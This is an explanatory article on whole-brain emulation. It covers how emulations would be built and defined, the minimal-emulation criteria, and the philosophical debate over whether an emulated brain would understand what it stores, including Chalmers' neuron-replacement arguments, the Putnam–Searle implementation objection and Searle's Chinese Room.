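# Whole-brain emulation: whether a simulated human brain would understand what it stores, how fast it could run, and whether it offers a route to aligned AI

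## What a whole-brain emulation is

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's internal workings at some chosen level of detail and, as a result, behaves as that brain would. The informal name is "uploading". To make one, researchers would scan a brain, work out from the scan how its cells connect and respond to one another, and run the result as software. Nobody has done this for a human or any other mammal. The nearest working models cover worms, fish larvae and flies, and they leave out a lot of biology.

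Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) set out the modern form of the idea in *Whole Brain Emulation*, after a workshop at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) surveyed scientific progress towards it in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. They give several reasons for wanting an emulation. Neuroscientists could experiment on it freely, and clinicians could use it to try out treatments. Some people also hope that AI modelled on the human brain would be easier to align with human values. Much of the philosophical dispute is about whether a running emulation would understand what the brain had learned or would merely produce the right words and movements, and the hope for alignment partly depends on the answer.

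### From a brain to a running model

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, according to the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle. A neuron collects signals from other cells. When these push its voltage past a threshold, it fires a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts about a millisecond. The spike travels along the cell's output fibre to its synapses, the junctions with other neurons, where it usually triggers the release of a chemical that makes the next cell more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength and change with use. Neuroscientists think that lasting changes in synapses store much of what a brain learns, and they call the physical change behind a single memory an engram. Other chemicals, called neuromodulators, spread more widely and alter how whole groups of neurons respond.

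Zanichelli and colleagues divide emulation into three capabilities: recording the brain's activity, mapping its structure, and running a model with a body and surroundings.

Researchers record neural activity while the animal is alive. Electrodes detect single spikes, but only from hundreds or a few thousand cells at a time. Microscopes can follow far more cells by imaging fluorescent indicators, but usually too slowly to tell one spike from the next. Researchers can also use light to switch chosen neurons on or off (optogenetics) and watch which others respond. This shows which neurons influence which others, not only which ones fire together. The recordings help set the model's parameters and provide a benchmark for judging the model afterwards.

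Mapping destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the dead tissue with chemicals, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image each one, typically with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. This produces a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, down to individual synapses. Electron microscope images contain little information about the molecules at each synapse, which help determine its strength.

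To run the model, computational neuroscientists turn these data into equations. The simulated neurons range from simple units that add up inputs and fire at a threshold to detailed models of the channels that let charged particles through the cell's membrane. Researchers also connect the model to a simulated or robotic body, feed it sensory signals and compare its movements with the original animal's. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that accurate behaviour would require simulating the brain and only some parts of the body.

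Their roadmap listed the main capabilities differently: scanning the brain, interpreting the scan, and running the software. The newer scheme treats recording from living brains as a separate capability, which is a problem for human emulation because Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recording at the level of single neurons to remain extremely difficult in mammals for the foreseeable future. Mapping is slow too, but it does not face the same physical limits, because dead tissue can be scanned slowly. It still has far to go, since the largest human sample mapped at synaptic resolution is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain. Their strategy is to measure both structure and activity in small animals, learn to predict one from the other, and apply the method to larger brains. Most of what the neurons in a human emulation do would then be inferred from how they look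 and what they contain.

Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesise that builders could emulate a brain without understanding how it produces thought. They would need a sufficient database of low-level facts about the brain and the local update rules, which describe how neurons and synapses change from moment to moment. If some rhythm of firing is important for thinking, and it arises from the properties of the cells, then a correct model of the cells will produce the rhythm whether or not anyone knows what it is for. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that builders would still need some grasp of function to recognise which data are relevant and to test the result.

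### Simulation and emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom use "simulation" more narrowly than people do in ordinary speech, where it covers any computer model of a brain. In their usage, a simulation matches a system's outward results, while an emulation also matches the internal causes that produce them. Zanichelli and colleagues adopt the distinction and add that an emulation should behave like the original "for the same underlying reasons".

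The 2008 roadmap also defines emulation formally. Let x(t) be the state of the brain at time t, I its inputs and O its outputs. The state changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and the outputs depend on the state, so that O(t) = g(x(t)). A model has its own state X(t) and its own rules, F and G. The model *simulates* the brain if, starting from a matching state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs, all within some tolerance. It *emulates* the brain if F is also the same rule as f when each state of the model is paired with a state of the brain. This extra condition excludes a model that goes through quite different inner states and gives the correct outputs only because G is designed to produce them.

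Taken literally, the definition is too strict. Even a network of three neurons can be chaotic, so tiny initial differences between the model and the brain grow until the two behave differently. But brains are noisy too, and they still think coherently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. Such a model might not do exactly what the original did, but its behavior would be within the range of what the original might well have done.

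Both definitions also depend on a chosen level of detail, so calling a model an "emulation" does not establish that the level was a good choice. The roadmap's approach relies on scale separation, which means that a system's behavior at one level does not depend on the fine detail below it. Programmers can emulate an old computer by copying its logic operations and ignoring the electric currents underneath, because the logic does not depend on the fine detail of the currents. Turbulent fluid cannot be simplified in this way because small eddies keep affecting large ones. Whole-brain emulation is feasible only if brains have scale separation at a level of detail that a computer could handle. An informal poll at the Oxford workshop put the likely level somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track the concentrations of chemicals inside cells, but nobody has yet shown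 that it lies in that range.

Usage varies outside these two works. *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) describes an emulation as a mechanistic simulation at the scale of the whole brain. Philosophers often call any computer model of a mind a simulation, however closely it follows the brain.

### The diary

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a large language model, a program that learns statistical patterns in text, trained on one person's diary. Such a model could pick up the diarist's style and opinions and write convincing new entries. It is a simulation of the diarist in the narrow sense.

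Suppose the diary's author nearly drowned in a lake at the age of six and never wrote about it. Many different brains could have produced exactly the same diary, including some that remember the lake, some that remember a house fire, and some that remember neither. Training a model on the text can't determine which of these brains the author had. Asked about a frightening moment in childhood, the model would most likely invent a plausible one. An emulation of the author's brain could instead answer from the memory itself. If the scan captured the engram and the update rules are right, the question would trigger activity that reaches the engram, and the answer would come from there. If no such engram exists, the emulation could report that it remembers nothing of the kind.

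This contrast is slightly oversimplified. People also invent memories they sincerely believe, and a faithful emulation of someone prone to this would do the same. A developer could also train the diary model to admit ignorance more often without making it any more like a brain. The two systems differ in where their answers come from, which a single correct answer does not reveal. If the diary had described the lake, both might have told the story equally well.

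The example also conflates two differences, one in data and one in mechanism. The report attributes the failure to an information bottleneck, since a diary contains far less information than is needed to specify its writer's brain. But that bottleneck would limit any learner. Even a model with perfectly brain-like neurons would have to guess about the lake if it were fitted only to the diary. To do better, an emulation needs both the right sort of inner workings and a scan that captured the particular physical details storing the memory.

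### What counts as a minimal emulation

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines a "minimal brain emulation" as a model that meets the minimum requirements for being called an emulation. The report's website lists five. The model must cover approximately all the neurons, follow an accurate synapse-level connectome, include a diversity of cell types, use at least point neurons (which treat each cell as a single point without shape), and run at the timescale of spikes. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons proposes a stricter working definition, which he calls biologically faithful emulation.

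| Feature | Minimal emulation, Zanichelli and colleagues | Biologically faithful emulation, Schons |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Approximately all neurons | All neurons |
| Wiring | Accurate connectome at synaptic level | Verified wiring diagram |
| Cell types | Diverse | Diverse, including cells other than neurons |
| Neuron model | Point neurons or better | Detailed neurons with several compartments |
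| Timing | Timescale of spikes | Milliseconds |
| Change with experience | Not on the list | Full growth and pruning of connections |
| Neuromodulators | Not on the list | Interacting systems with feedback |
| Body | Not on the list | Virtual body |

The minimal list does not require a model to change with experience, which is its most important omission for questions about memory and understanding. A model whose synapses never changed could meet all five requirements. It might be able to use everything the original brain had learned, yet be unable to form lasting memories of new conversations.

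The September 2025 text of the report sets the threshold for a "whole" brain at 90% of the neurons, while the website sets it at 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. A model of a human brain could therefore be missing about 8.6 billion neurons under the first threshold, or 4.3 billion under the second. Because each threshold is a proportion of the total, a model could meet it and still lack some small region on which a person's memories depend.

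Zanichelli and colleagues say that meeting the baseline does not show that an emulation is faithful. They define faithfulness quantitatively, as how well the model's predictions match a biological reference. Two models might use the same connectome and the same kind of neuron but assign different strengths to the synapses. Both would qualify as minimal emulations, but one might predict the living brain's activity well while the other produced something like a seizure.

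### Four questions

Sandberg and Bostrom rank degrees of success from a bare list of parts, through a model that behaves like a typical member of the species, up to an emulation of one individual that keeps most of that individual's memories and skills. Beyond this they list three more levels, which they decline to pursue: an emulation that could fill a person's social role, one that is conscious, and one that counts as the same person. Zanichelli and colleagues also set aside consciousness and the preservation of personality. Understanding has no level of its own in the 2008 ranking, and it is easily confused with related properties. The drowning memory helps to separate four questions.

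- **Does the scan capture what was learned?** The engram of the lake is some pattern of physical change. Either the scan and the model built from it preserve enough of that pattern to recover the memory, or they don't. This is a question for neuroscience.
- **Does the running model understand it?** Suppose that the emulation says "I nearly drowned when I was six". Its state has content if it is about something, here an event in a lake, and represents that event as having been a certain way. To understand, in the sense at issue, is to have states with content and to be able to use them in inference, speech and action: to conclude, say, that a canoe trip is a bad idea, and to refuse it for that reason.
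- **Is it conscious?** Recalling the lake might feel like something to the emulation, or there might be nothing that it is like.
- **Is it the same person?** The "I" in that sentence may refer to the one who was in the water or to a newcomer with inherited memories.

Answering one of these questions does not necessarily settle the others. A diary preserves information without understanding it, so a successful scan does not guarantee understanding. If technicians started two emulations from one scan, both might understand the memory equally well, although they could hardly both be numerically the same person as the original. Understanding and consciousness are harder to separate, because some philosophers hold that nothing understands unless it is conscious.

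On whether the running model understands, there are three main positions, and each takes a successful scan for granted.

According to functionalism, a mental state is defined by what causes it, how it affects other mental states and what behaviour it leads to. On this view, an emulation that reproduced these causal relations in enough detail would understand what the brain understood, whatever material it ran on.

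Opponents reply that computing a brain's activity step by step is not the same as having the brain's power to produce thought. On their view, even a perfect emulation might say all the right things and understand none of them. They usually use "simulation" broadly enough to include emulation, and contrast simulating a brain with duplicating one. According to the paper *Duplicating the Brain*, philosophers often draw this contrast but have rarely worked it out in detail.

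Externalists hold that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's history or surroundings. If they are right, two systems with identical inner workings could think about different things, and even a perfectly detailed brain scan could not alone determine what an emulation's thoughts are about. The emulation's word "lake" might refer to the lake where a child once nearly drowned, but that would depend partly on how the emulation is connected to that child's past and to the world it now runs in.

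## The case that copying the brain's organisation copies its understanding

Anna believes that Paris is the capital of France. If someone asks her for the capital, she says "Paris". When she hears that the French president has flown back to the capital, she concludes that he is in Paris. If she read that the government had moved to Lyon, she would change her mind. Functionalists hold that having the belief is just having a state that plays this role in what she says, infers and revises. On their view, an emulation of Anna's brain that contained a state with the same role would have the belief too.

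In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012), the philosopher David Chalmers develops this thought into an argument that the right computation is enough for a mind. He wrote the paper in 1993 and takes its account of belief from earlier work by David Armstrong and David Lewis.

### What survives a change of material

Chalmers describes a brain's organisation by specifying its parts, the states each part can be in, and how each part's next state depends on the other parts and on signals from outside, but not what the parts are made of. He calls a property an *organisational invariant* if a system keeps it through every change that preserves this pattern of interaction.

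Most properties depend on more than a system's internal organisation. An aeroplane that has landed can keep all its internal workings, but it is no longer flying. A stomach rebuilt from metal parts that interact in the original pattern would extract no energy from food. Other properties do carry over to a copy. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, an excerpt from his longer paper *The Singularity* (2010), points out that a simulated rainstorm is not wet, whereas a simulated computer is a computer. (He uses "simulation" in the broad sense that includes emulation.) So calling an emulated mind "only a simulation" does not show that it would lack understanding, because that depends on whether understanding is more like wetness or more like computing.

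The first premise of the argument is that mental properties depending only on what is inside the head are organisational invariants, meaning that any system with the same organisation has them. The second is that a program can specify the organisation of any system whose parts have finitely many relevant states. The conclusion is that a machine running the right program has the brain's organisation, and with it those mental properties.

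The claim about programs assumes that a computer can calculate what neurons do. Chalmers thinks the evidence from physics strongly favours this, and that noise in the brain would prevent any dependence on infinitely precise quantities. If he is wrong about neurons, invariance could still be true, but no computer would have the organisation it applies to. In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen similarly argues that invariance is consistent with laws of nature under which only neurons, glia (the brain's other main type of cell) and similar materials could realise the organisation that consciousness needs. A builder therefore has to show separately that the computer has the right organisation.

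For beliefs, the claim of invariance follows almost directly from functionalism. If causal roles define beliefs, two systems that share all their internal causal relations share their beliefs. Chalmers claims only that organisation preserves the brain's own contribution to a mental state, and he makes an exception for whatever depends partly on the environment. If France moved its capital overnight, Anna would wake up with the same brain and the same inclination to say "Paris", but she would no longer know that Paris is the capital, because it wouldn't be true.

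He also requires the description to be detailed enough to determine how the system would behave in any situation. He thinks a description at the level of individual neurons is probably detailed enough, and perhaps more detailed than necessary.

### Replacing Anna's neurons

None of this would persuade someone who doubts that causal roles define beliefs. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, offers a thought experiment meant to challenge such doubts, although he designed it for conscious experience. Earlier philosophers had discussed versions of it.

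Surgeons replace one neuron in Anna's brain with a silicon chip. The chip detects the electrical and chemical signals that would have reached the neuron, calculates how the neuron would have responded, and delivers that same response to the neighbouring cells. Anna still says "Paris" when someone asks about France, and still draws the same conclusions about the president's whereabouts.

Next the surgeons replace a neighbouring neuron. The two chips can exchange digital signals directly, without converting them into chemistry. As the surgeons go on, the patch of silicon spreads, and it needs chemical signals only at its edges. If glia affect the processing, the surgeons replace them as well. Halfway through, some of the cells that store what Anna learned about Paris are neurons and others are chips. She would still correct a child who said that the capital of France was Marseille. At the end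 she has no neurons left, and a silicon brain controls her body. Throughout the series, the state that began as her belief about Paris has had the same causes and effects.

The silicon brain has a separate chip for every neuron, whereas in an emulation on an ordinary computer, a processor would update many simulated neurons in turn. Chalmers extends the series to cover this case. He imagines replacing each chip with a tiny worker who does that neuron's job. Two neighbouring workers are then replaced by one, who does both jobs and keeps a written record of each neuron's state. The mergers continue until a single worker maintains all the records. The records now do what numbers in a computer's memory would do, and Chalmers sees no point in the series at which the organisation disappears. He argues that the understanding, if there is any, belongs to the whole system and not to the worker, and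 he gives the same answer to John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man follows rules for symbols he cannot read.

### The argument about experience

Chalmers supposes, for the sake of argument, that the all-silicon brain has no conscious experience. Then experience must have disappeared somewhere along the series. It might have gone from full to absent when a single neuron was replaced. That would be a discontinuity unlike any other in nature, and the point where it happened would be arbitrary.

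The alternative is that experience fades. Chalmers imagines Joe, halfway through the series, watching a basketball game. Joe exclaims about the bright red uniforms but experiences only a tepid pink. He reasons as well as anyone, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing and can never find out. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he rejects the assumption that led to it.

His other version uses a switch. If silicon brains have different experiences from neural ones, then somewhere in the series, replacing at most a tenth of the brain must make a noticeable difference to experience. Surgeons install a silicon copy of the relevant circuit beside the neural one, with a switch to choose which is in control. Flipping the switch back and forth changes the person's experience of an apple between red and blue. But the organisation stays the same, so the person cannot notice the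 change, even while paying full attention.

Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, does not find this absurd. If what passes from the back of the brain to the front stays exactly the same, introspection might well miss a real change in experience. This is a serious objection, because the evidence that people notice such changes comes from brains that have not been altered in this way. A trial could not settle the matter, because the chips guarantee that the subject would report no change, whether or not the report is true. Chalmers acknowledges that the report would not be proof and presents the argument as a case for plausibility, though he thinks the evidence would be hard to dispute.

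### Whether the argument carries over to understanding

If the all-silicon Anna understands nothing, her belief about Paris must have disappeared at some point. A sudden loss would be as arbitrary as before. A gradual loss is less of a problem for an opponent than it was with Joe, because Joe was supposed to be mistaken about himself. If Anna's thoughts about Paris are losing their content, her thought "I know what the capital of France is" may be losing its content too, and a state that is not about anything cannot be a false judgement. She would gradually stop making judgements at all, so the absurdity Chalmers relied on would never arise.

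Chalmers makes a better argument about understanding in his reply to Searle. Searle imagines a patient whose consciousness shrinks as silicon chips replace his neurons. The patient wants to cry out that he is going blind, but hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers answers that there is "simply no room in the system" for these new thoughts. The remaining neurons are doing what they always did, and Searle would hardly suggest that the chips are supporting the patient's horror. If beliefs could change this much without any change in organisation, the link between beliefs and brains would be arbitrary.

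This reply works best against the claim that Anna acquires new beliefs. An opponent might say instead that her old belief gradually disappears, which requires no room for a new one. To rule this out, Chalmers needs the more general premise that **the content of a belief, so far as it depends on what is inside the head, cannot change or disappear unless something in the system's functioning changes.** An opponent has to deny this premise, and so must hold that two systems could match in every internal interaction, and in everything they would say and do under any circumstances, while one believed that Paris was the capital of France and the other believed nothing.

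Stated like that, the premise is very close to functionalism itself, so the thought experiment doesn't independently prove functionalism about belief. It does show that anyone who rejects functionalism must either name a neuron at which Anna stops understanding geography or accept a long middle stretch in which she half-understands it while passing every possible examination in it. When people half-understand something in ordinary life, it shows in what they can and can't do.

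The original argument is more useful against philosophers who tie understanding to consciousness. If Anna's experience survives the replacements and her belief still does everything it did before, the final Anna meets both of their requirements for understanding. To deny that she understands, they would have to accept that someone like Joe could exist, or that experience could disappear suddenly.

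In a 2011 note added to the 1993 paper, Chalmers writes that computation alone cannot fully explain states with content, since conscious experience and the environment both play a part. He still holds that, given the actual laws of nature, the right organisation brings a mind with it. On this view, we can coherently imagine a copy of Anna's organisation without consciousness, just as we can imagine a world without gravity, but nobody could build such a copy.

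The switch experiment also cannot test whether speed or history affects experience, because the circuits must run at the same speed and the person's past cannot be varied. Chalmers doubts that either could alter experience by itself. He can answer most of the worry about speed by imagining a fast emulation slowed down to match the brain. History is a bigger problem for understanding than for experience, because externalists hold for independent reasons that the past helps to determine what thoughts are about.

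### How a role could give a state its content

A thermostat also has states with causes and effects, but few people think it has beliefs about capitals. Functionalists therefore need to explain why a state with Anna's sort of causal role is about Paris. The best-known attempt is conceptual-role semantics, which holds that a thought gets its content from how it is used in thinking. *Conceptual Role Semantics*, a survey of the view, contrasts this with the idea that thoughts have intrinsic content before anyone uses them.

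Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, explains that the role of a thought includes both its actual effects and those it would have had in different circumstances. It excludes effects unrelated to meaning, such as any boost that happy thoughts give the immune system. The clearest example is the word "and". Someone who moves from two separate claims to the claim that joins them with "and", and from the joint claim back to each part, has grasped what "and" means. Scientific terms also fit the theory well. Students learn terms such as "force" and "mass" together, by using them to solve problems, because defining any one of them leads back to the others.

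Anna's concept of a capital works in a similar way. It is linked to her concepts of government, country and city, and her belief about Paris is linked to what she would say on a quiz show and where she would go to see the French parliament. An emulation that reproduced her brain's organisation would reproduce these links, including any she has never used. Both she and the emulation would say no if asked whether the French parliament meets in Nice, even if nobody had ever asked her before.

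Block distinguishes a weak version of the theory, in which a state has some content or other because it has a role of the right general kind, from a strong version, in which the role also determines which content it has. The weak version would be enough to show that the emulation has thoughts. To show that it believes specifically that Paris is the capital of France, a functionalist needs the strong version or some further source of content.

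The strong version faces several difficulties. Suppose Anna also says that Sydney is the capital of Australia. She might have a false belief about capitals, or she might use "capital" to mean a country's most famous city. Her actual answers could be the same in both cases, and theorists disagree about whether her willingness to correct herself would show which is true. Another worry is that if every link counts towards meaning, no two people ever mean quite the same thing. If only some links count, defenders of the view have to specify which ones. Block concludes that the view is more a framework than a theory.

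These problems matter less for an emulation than for the theory in general. A philosopher who wants to define "capital" has to decide which links matter, but a faithful emulation would keep all of them. It would also keep Anna's mistakes and her readiness to correct them. If something in her head makes her wrong about Sydney, rather than just odd in her use of words, the emulation would have that too. But if every link counts, a scan that lost some of Anna's memories of France would slightly alter the meaning of everything connected with them. Defenders can reply that similar meanings are good enough, since ordinary people get by with them.

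The role the word "Paris" plays inside the head may still not settle which city it refers to. Some defenders of role-based theories divide meaning into an internal role and an external connection that fixes reference. Others, including Gilbert Harman, count connections to the world as part of the role itself. On either view, the emulation would inherit the internal part from the scan, but what its words refer to would need further explanation.

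### Whether a wall could run the emulation

All of this assumes there is a fact about which program a physical object is running. Searle denied this, arguing that under a suitable interpretation his wall could count as running the word processor WordStar. Hilary Putnam offered a detailed proof of a similar claim in 1988. If they are right, the wall also runs Anna's emulation, and functionalists must either accept that the wall has beliefs about Paris or give up the idea that computation is enough for a mind.

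Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs the proof. Putnam starts with a simple machine that alternates between two states, A and B. A rock observed from 12:00 to 12:07 is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because light, gravity and other influences keep changing it slightly. Those seven minutes can be divided into seven stages, with the first, third, fifth and seventh labelled "A" and the others "B". Under these labels, the rock passes through the sequence ABABABA, as the machine would. The same method works for any machine of this type, however long its sequence of states, because the labels are assigned afterwards.

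Chalmers objects that the labels record only what happened. To run a program, an object must also be one that would move to the right next state from any of the program's states, whether or not it ever enters them. A small change in the weather at 12:03 might have sent the rock into a state with no label. Most programs also contain steps that a particular run never uses, and nothing in the rock corresponds to those.

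Chalmers then shows how to partly repair the proof. The repaired version covers any object that has a clock, which ticks through its states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Such an object satisfies the "would" conditions for every machine of Putnam's type. Chalmers takes this to show that machines with no inputs and no separate parts are too simple to describe a mind.

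Adding inputs doesn't entirely solve the problem. A device that always prints zero behaves the same as one that works out whether its input is a prime number and then prints zero regardless. If the simple device has a dial and keeps a record of its past inputs, we can match its overall states to those of the prime-tester, so it counts as running the same program. Functionalism would then come close to the view that behaviour is all there is to a mind.

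Chalmers therefore describes programs by the states of many separate parts, each of which depends on the others in a specified way. To run such a program, a physical system needs a distinct part for each part of the program, and its parts must interact correctly for every possible combination of their states. For a program with 1,000 parts, each with ten possible states, this means at least 10^1000 conditions, and he sees no reason to expect a wall to meet them. For the same reason, an emulation has to match the brain's parts as well as its overall sequence of states.

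Chalmers admits that the definition still allows some false cases, in which every part keeps a record of the whole system's past. With only three parts, such a system would grow by a factor of about 5 × 10^47 in 100 steps, so it would never occur in practice. The definition may also be too strict, which is a more practical problem for emulation. It assigns each part of the program to its own region of the machine, but real computers often move data around, so the number for one neuron's voltage might occupy different memory locations at different times. Chalmers suggests a looser test of independence between parts, or a definition in two stages, but leaves the details open. Shagrir, in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, objects that one physical system might satisfy the definition for several minds at once. Chalmers accepts that a powerful computer running two suitable programs could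 have two minds, but Shagrir thinks that such cases undermine the claim that computation is sufficient for a mind.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, tries to defend the objection with a weaker claim. He argues that, over a limited period, any open physical system goes through the same sequence of states as a given program on one particular run. If a mind needed only the sequence that actually occurs, the wall would be a problem again. This argument has some force for consciousness, since it is odd to think that Anna's present experience could depend on a connection in her brain that is currently inactive.

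The objection that a wall could match the emulation's states is much weaker when applied to understanding. Whether Anna knows that Paris is the capital of France depends largely on what she could do with the fact if she needed to. A wall might have matched the emulation's states while the emulation answered one question about France. But if someone had asked about Italy, the emulation would have said "Rome", and nothing in the wall would have corresponded to that answer. A recording of Anna's answers fails for the same reason.

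Chalmers uses the same account of running a program to answer Searle's claim that programs contain only syntax, or formal symbols, and so can't produce meaning. A program on paper is just symbols, but a machine running it is a physical object in which voltages cause changes in other voltages. Chalmers holds that any meaning belongs to the running machine and comes from those causes.

### Copying a brain without decoding it

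A modern laptop can run the original WordStar word processor if someone copies its bytes correctly from an old disk and an emulator gives each instruction the effect it had on the old processor. Neither the person who copies the disk nor the programmer who writes the emulator has to read WordStar's code or know how it breaks a line.

Sandberg and Bostrom rely on a similar possibility when they hope that builders could emulate a brain without understanding thought. The scanned connections and synaptic strengths correspond to the disk, and the update rules to the processor. Functionalism adds a reason to expect the copy to understand as well as behave, because it holds that understanding depends on the organisation, which the builders copied without understanding it.

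Chalmers explains why builders may not need to know what any single part means. His definition of running a program does not mention meaning. In many neural networks, content belongs to patterns of activity across many units, and the individual units may have none. If Anna's brain is like this, no single neuron stands for Paris, and the builders could copy every neuron correctly without knowing where the belief is.

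The laptop comparison also shows how much the builders would have to know. They would have no equivalent of the instruction manual that engineers published for the old processor, because nobody designed neurons. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers describes tiny devices that attach to living neurons and learn to reproduce what each one does before replacing it. The designers of these devices would not need to know what a neuron is for, but they would need to know which of its activities to reproduce and how long to monitor them. The method also requires living neurons, because a scan of dead tissue records no activity.

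Suppose a device learned how a neuron fires over an hour but missed the slower strengthening and weakening of its synapses. Anna would still say "Paris" and still draw the right inferences about the French president. If the government then moved to Lyon, she might hear the news, repeat it a minute later and go back to saying "Paris" the next day. Part of her original belief's role was that lasting evidence could change it permanently, and her belief would now lack that part. Zanichelli and colleagues' minimal emulation could have the same defect.

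If a less accurate copy started with the wrong strengths for the synapses that store what Anna knows about France, its organisation would differ from hers. Functionalists would then have no reason to credit it with her belief. They would credit it only with the beliefs, if any, that its own organisation supported.

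## The case that a simulated brain would not understand

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, John Searle (1980) argued that no computer could understand anything just by running the right program, even one that simulated the firing of every neuron in a human brain. If he was right, an emulation of a person could name Paris as the capital of France whenever that person would, through the same internal steps, and still understand nothing about France.

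### The Chinese Room

Searle was answering AI researchers who said their programs understood stories. Roger Schank's group at Yale had written one that could handle a story like this: a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program would answer no, although the story doesn't mention it.

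Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagines himself in a locked room with sheets of Chinese writing and an English rulebook that tells him which shapes to pass out when certain other shapes come in. He doesn't know that the incoming sheets contain a story and questions about it, or that his replies are answers. The rulebook is so good that nobody can tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he has no idea that the story is about a hamburger. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so running the program can't be what produces understanding.

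Searle later condensed the argument into a short derivation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* gives his 1990 version, which goes roughly as follows.

1. Programs are formal, which means that they specify what to do with symbols by their shape alone.
2. Minds have contents.
3. Formal rules (syntax) are not enough by themselves to produce content (semantics).
4. So running a program is not enough by itself to produce a mind.

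Searle then adds that brains cause minds, and concludes that anything else that causes a mind must have causal powers at least equal to the brain's. In the 1980 paper, he allows that Martians might think with a different chemistry, and that an artificial nervous system with axons and dendrites sufficiently like ours would think too. He treats the question of which materials would work as empirical, but he denies that the program could be enough to produce a mind regardless of what runs it.

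Most of the dispute is about the third premise, which Searle's Chinese room is meant to support. The man in the room follows a rulebook for conversation, whereas an emulation would copy a brain. So someone could agree with Searle that following the rulebook doesn't produce understanding and still expect the emulation to understand.

### The same brain in water pipes

Researchers at Berkeley and MIT asked Searle to suppose that the program simulates the actual sequence of neuron firings in the brain of Lin, a Chinese speaker, as she reads the hamburger story and answers the question. The program and Lin's brain would then be doing the same thing at the level of the synapses. The researchers argued that if the machine did not understand the story, there would be no reason to say that Lin did.

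Searle called this the brain simulator reply. It surprised him, because he thought the whole idea of AI was that researchers could explain the mind without studying the brain. That complaint doesn't apply to whole-brain emulation, whose supporters have always planned to copy the brain in detail.

His main answer is another thought experiment. The man in the room now operates a huge set of water pipes, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse in Lin's brain. When Chinese symbols arrive, he looks up which valves to open and close. After all the right "firings", the answer comes out at the far end. Searle says that the man does not understand Chinese and neither do the pipes. In his view they reproduce only the formal structure of Lin's neuron firings and leave out what matters about her brain, "its causal properties, its ability to produce intentional states". (An intentional state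 is one that is about something.)

Searle's two thought experiments rest on different evidence. He could claim to know that he would not understand Chinese in the room, because people can usually tell whether they understand a language. Nobody can report what it is like to be a system of pipes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the claim that the pipes would not understand depends on an intuition that goes back to Gottfried Leibniz. Leibniz imagined enlarging a thinking machine until a visitor could walk into it like a mill. The visitor would find parts pushing against each other and nothing that explained a perception.

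But a visitor who walked around inside Lin's brain would have the same experience. The inventor Ray Kurzweil turned the argument against Searle. Brains work by changing the concentrations of chemicals that mean nothing in themselves, he argued, so by Searle's reasoning brains can't understand either. Searle can reply that we know brains produce understanding, because we have brains and we understand things. Nobody has comparable knowledge about pipes. That is a good reason to be less sure that the pipes understand than that Lin does, but it isn't evidence that the pipes understand nothing.

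The phrase "causal properties" is also less clear than it looks. The pipes have causal properties too, since opening one valve changes the flow through the next. Functionalists think this pattern of causes is what matters, and the pipes share it with Lin's neurons. Searle therefore needs neurons to have some further power, beyond their effects on one another and on the body, but he does not say what it is. He infers that it exists because brains understand and pipes don't, so anyone who is unsure whether the pipes understand has no reason to believe in it.

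### Who would do the understanding

The most common objection to the original room is that any understanding belongs to the whole system, including the rulebook, the stored symbols and the scratch paper, not to the man alone. This is known as the systems reply, and Chalmers also gives it.

Searle answers that the man could memorise everything, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for "hamburger". Searle makes the same argument about the pipes, since the man could learn the network by heart and perform the neuron firings in his imagination.

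The step from "he does not understand" to "nothing in him understands" is invalid. The philosopher Jack Copeland points out that modules in our brains may solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, although most people who catch one could not solve them. A person can therefore contain a process with abilities that the person lacks. *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) makes a similar point with names from Robert Louis Stevenson's story. Mr Hyde is the man who carries out the process, and Dr Jekyll is the process that conducts the Chinese conversation. Everyone can agree that Hyde understands no Chinese, but it doesn't follow that Jekyll understands none.

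It is also hard to have reliable intuitions about a man who has memorised a brain. If he updated one simulated neuron every second, he would need about 2,700 years to update all 86 billion once. Readers who picture him walking outdoors and chatting in Chinese are imagining something very different from what the example requires.

Searle's second objection was that the systems reply attributes understanding to too many things. At some level of description his stomach processes information, with food as the input, so perhaps it understands something too. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that all information processing is thought, but much less of one for a functionalist who thinks understanding requires particular causal roles. Nothing in a stomach believes that a hamburger was burned, concludes that an angry customer left it on the plate, and then drops that conclusion on learning that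 he came back for it.

A related objection, the virtual mind reply, is more precise about what might understand. It holds that a program might create a mind distinct from both the man and the room. A computer running a video game can similarly create two characters, one clever and one stupid. The machine can't be both, so the characters' traits don't belong to the machine.

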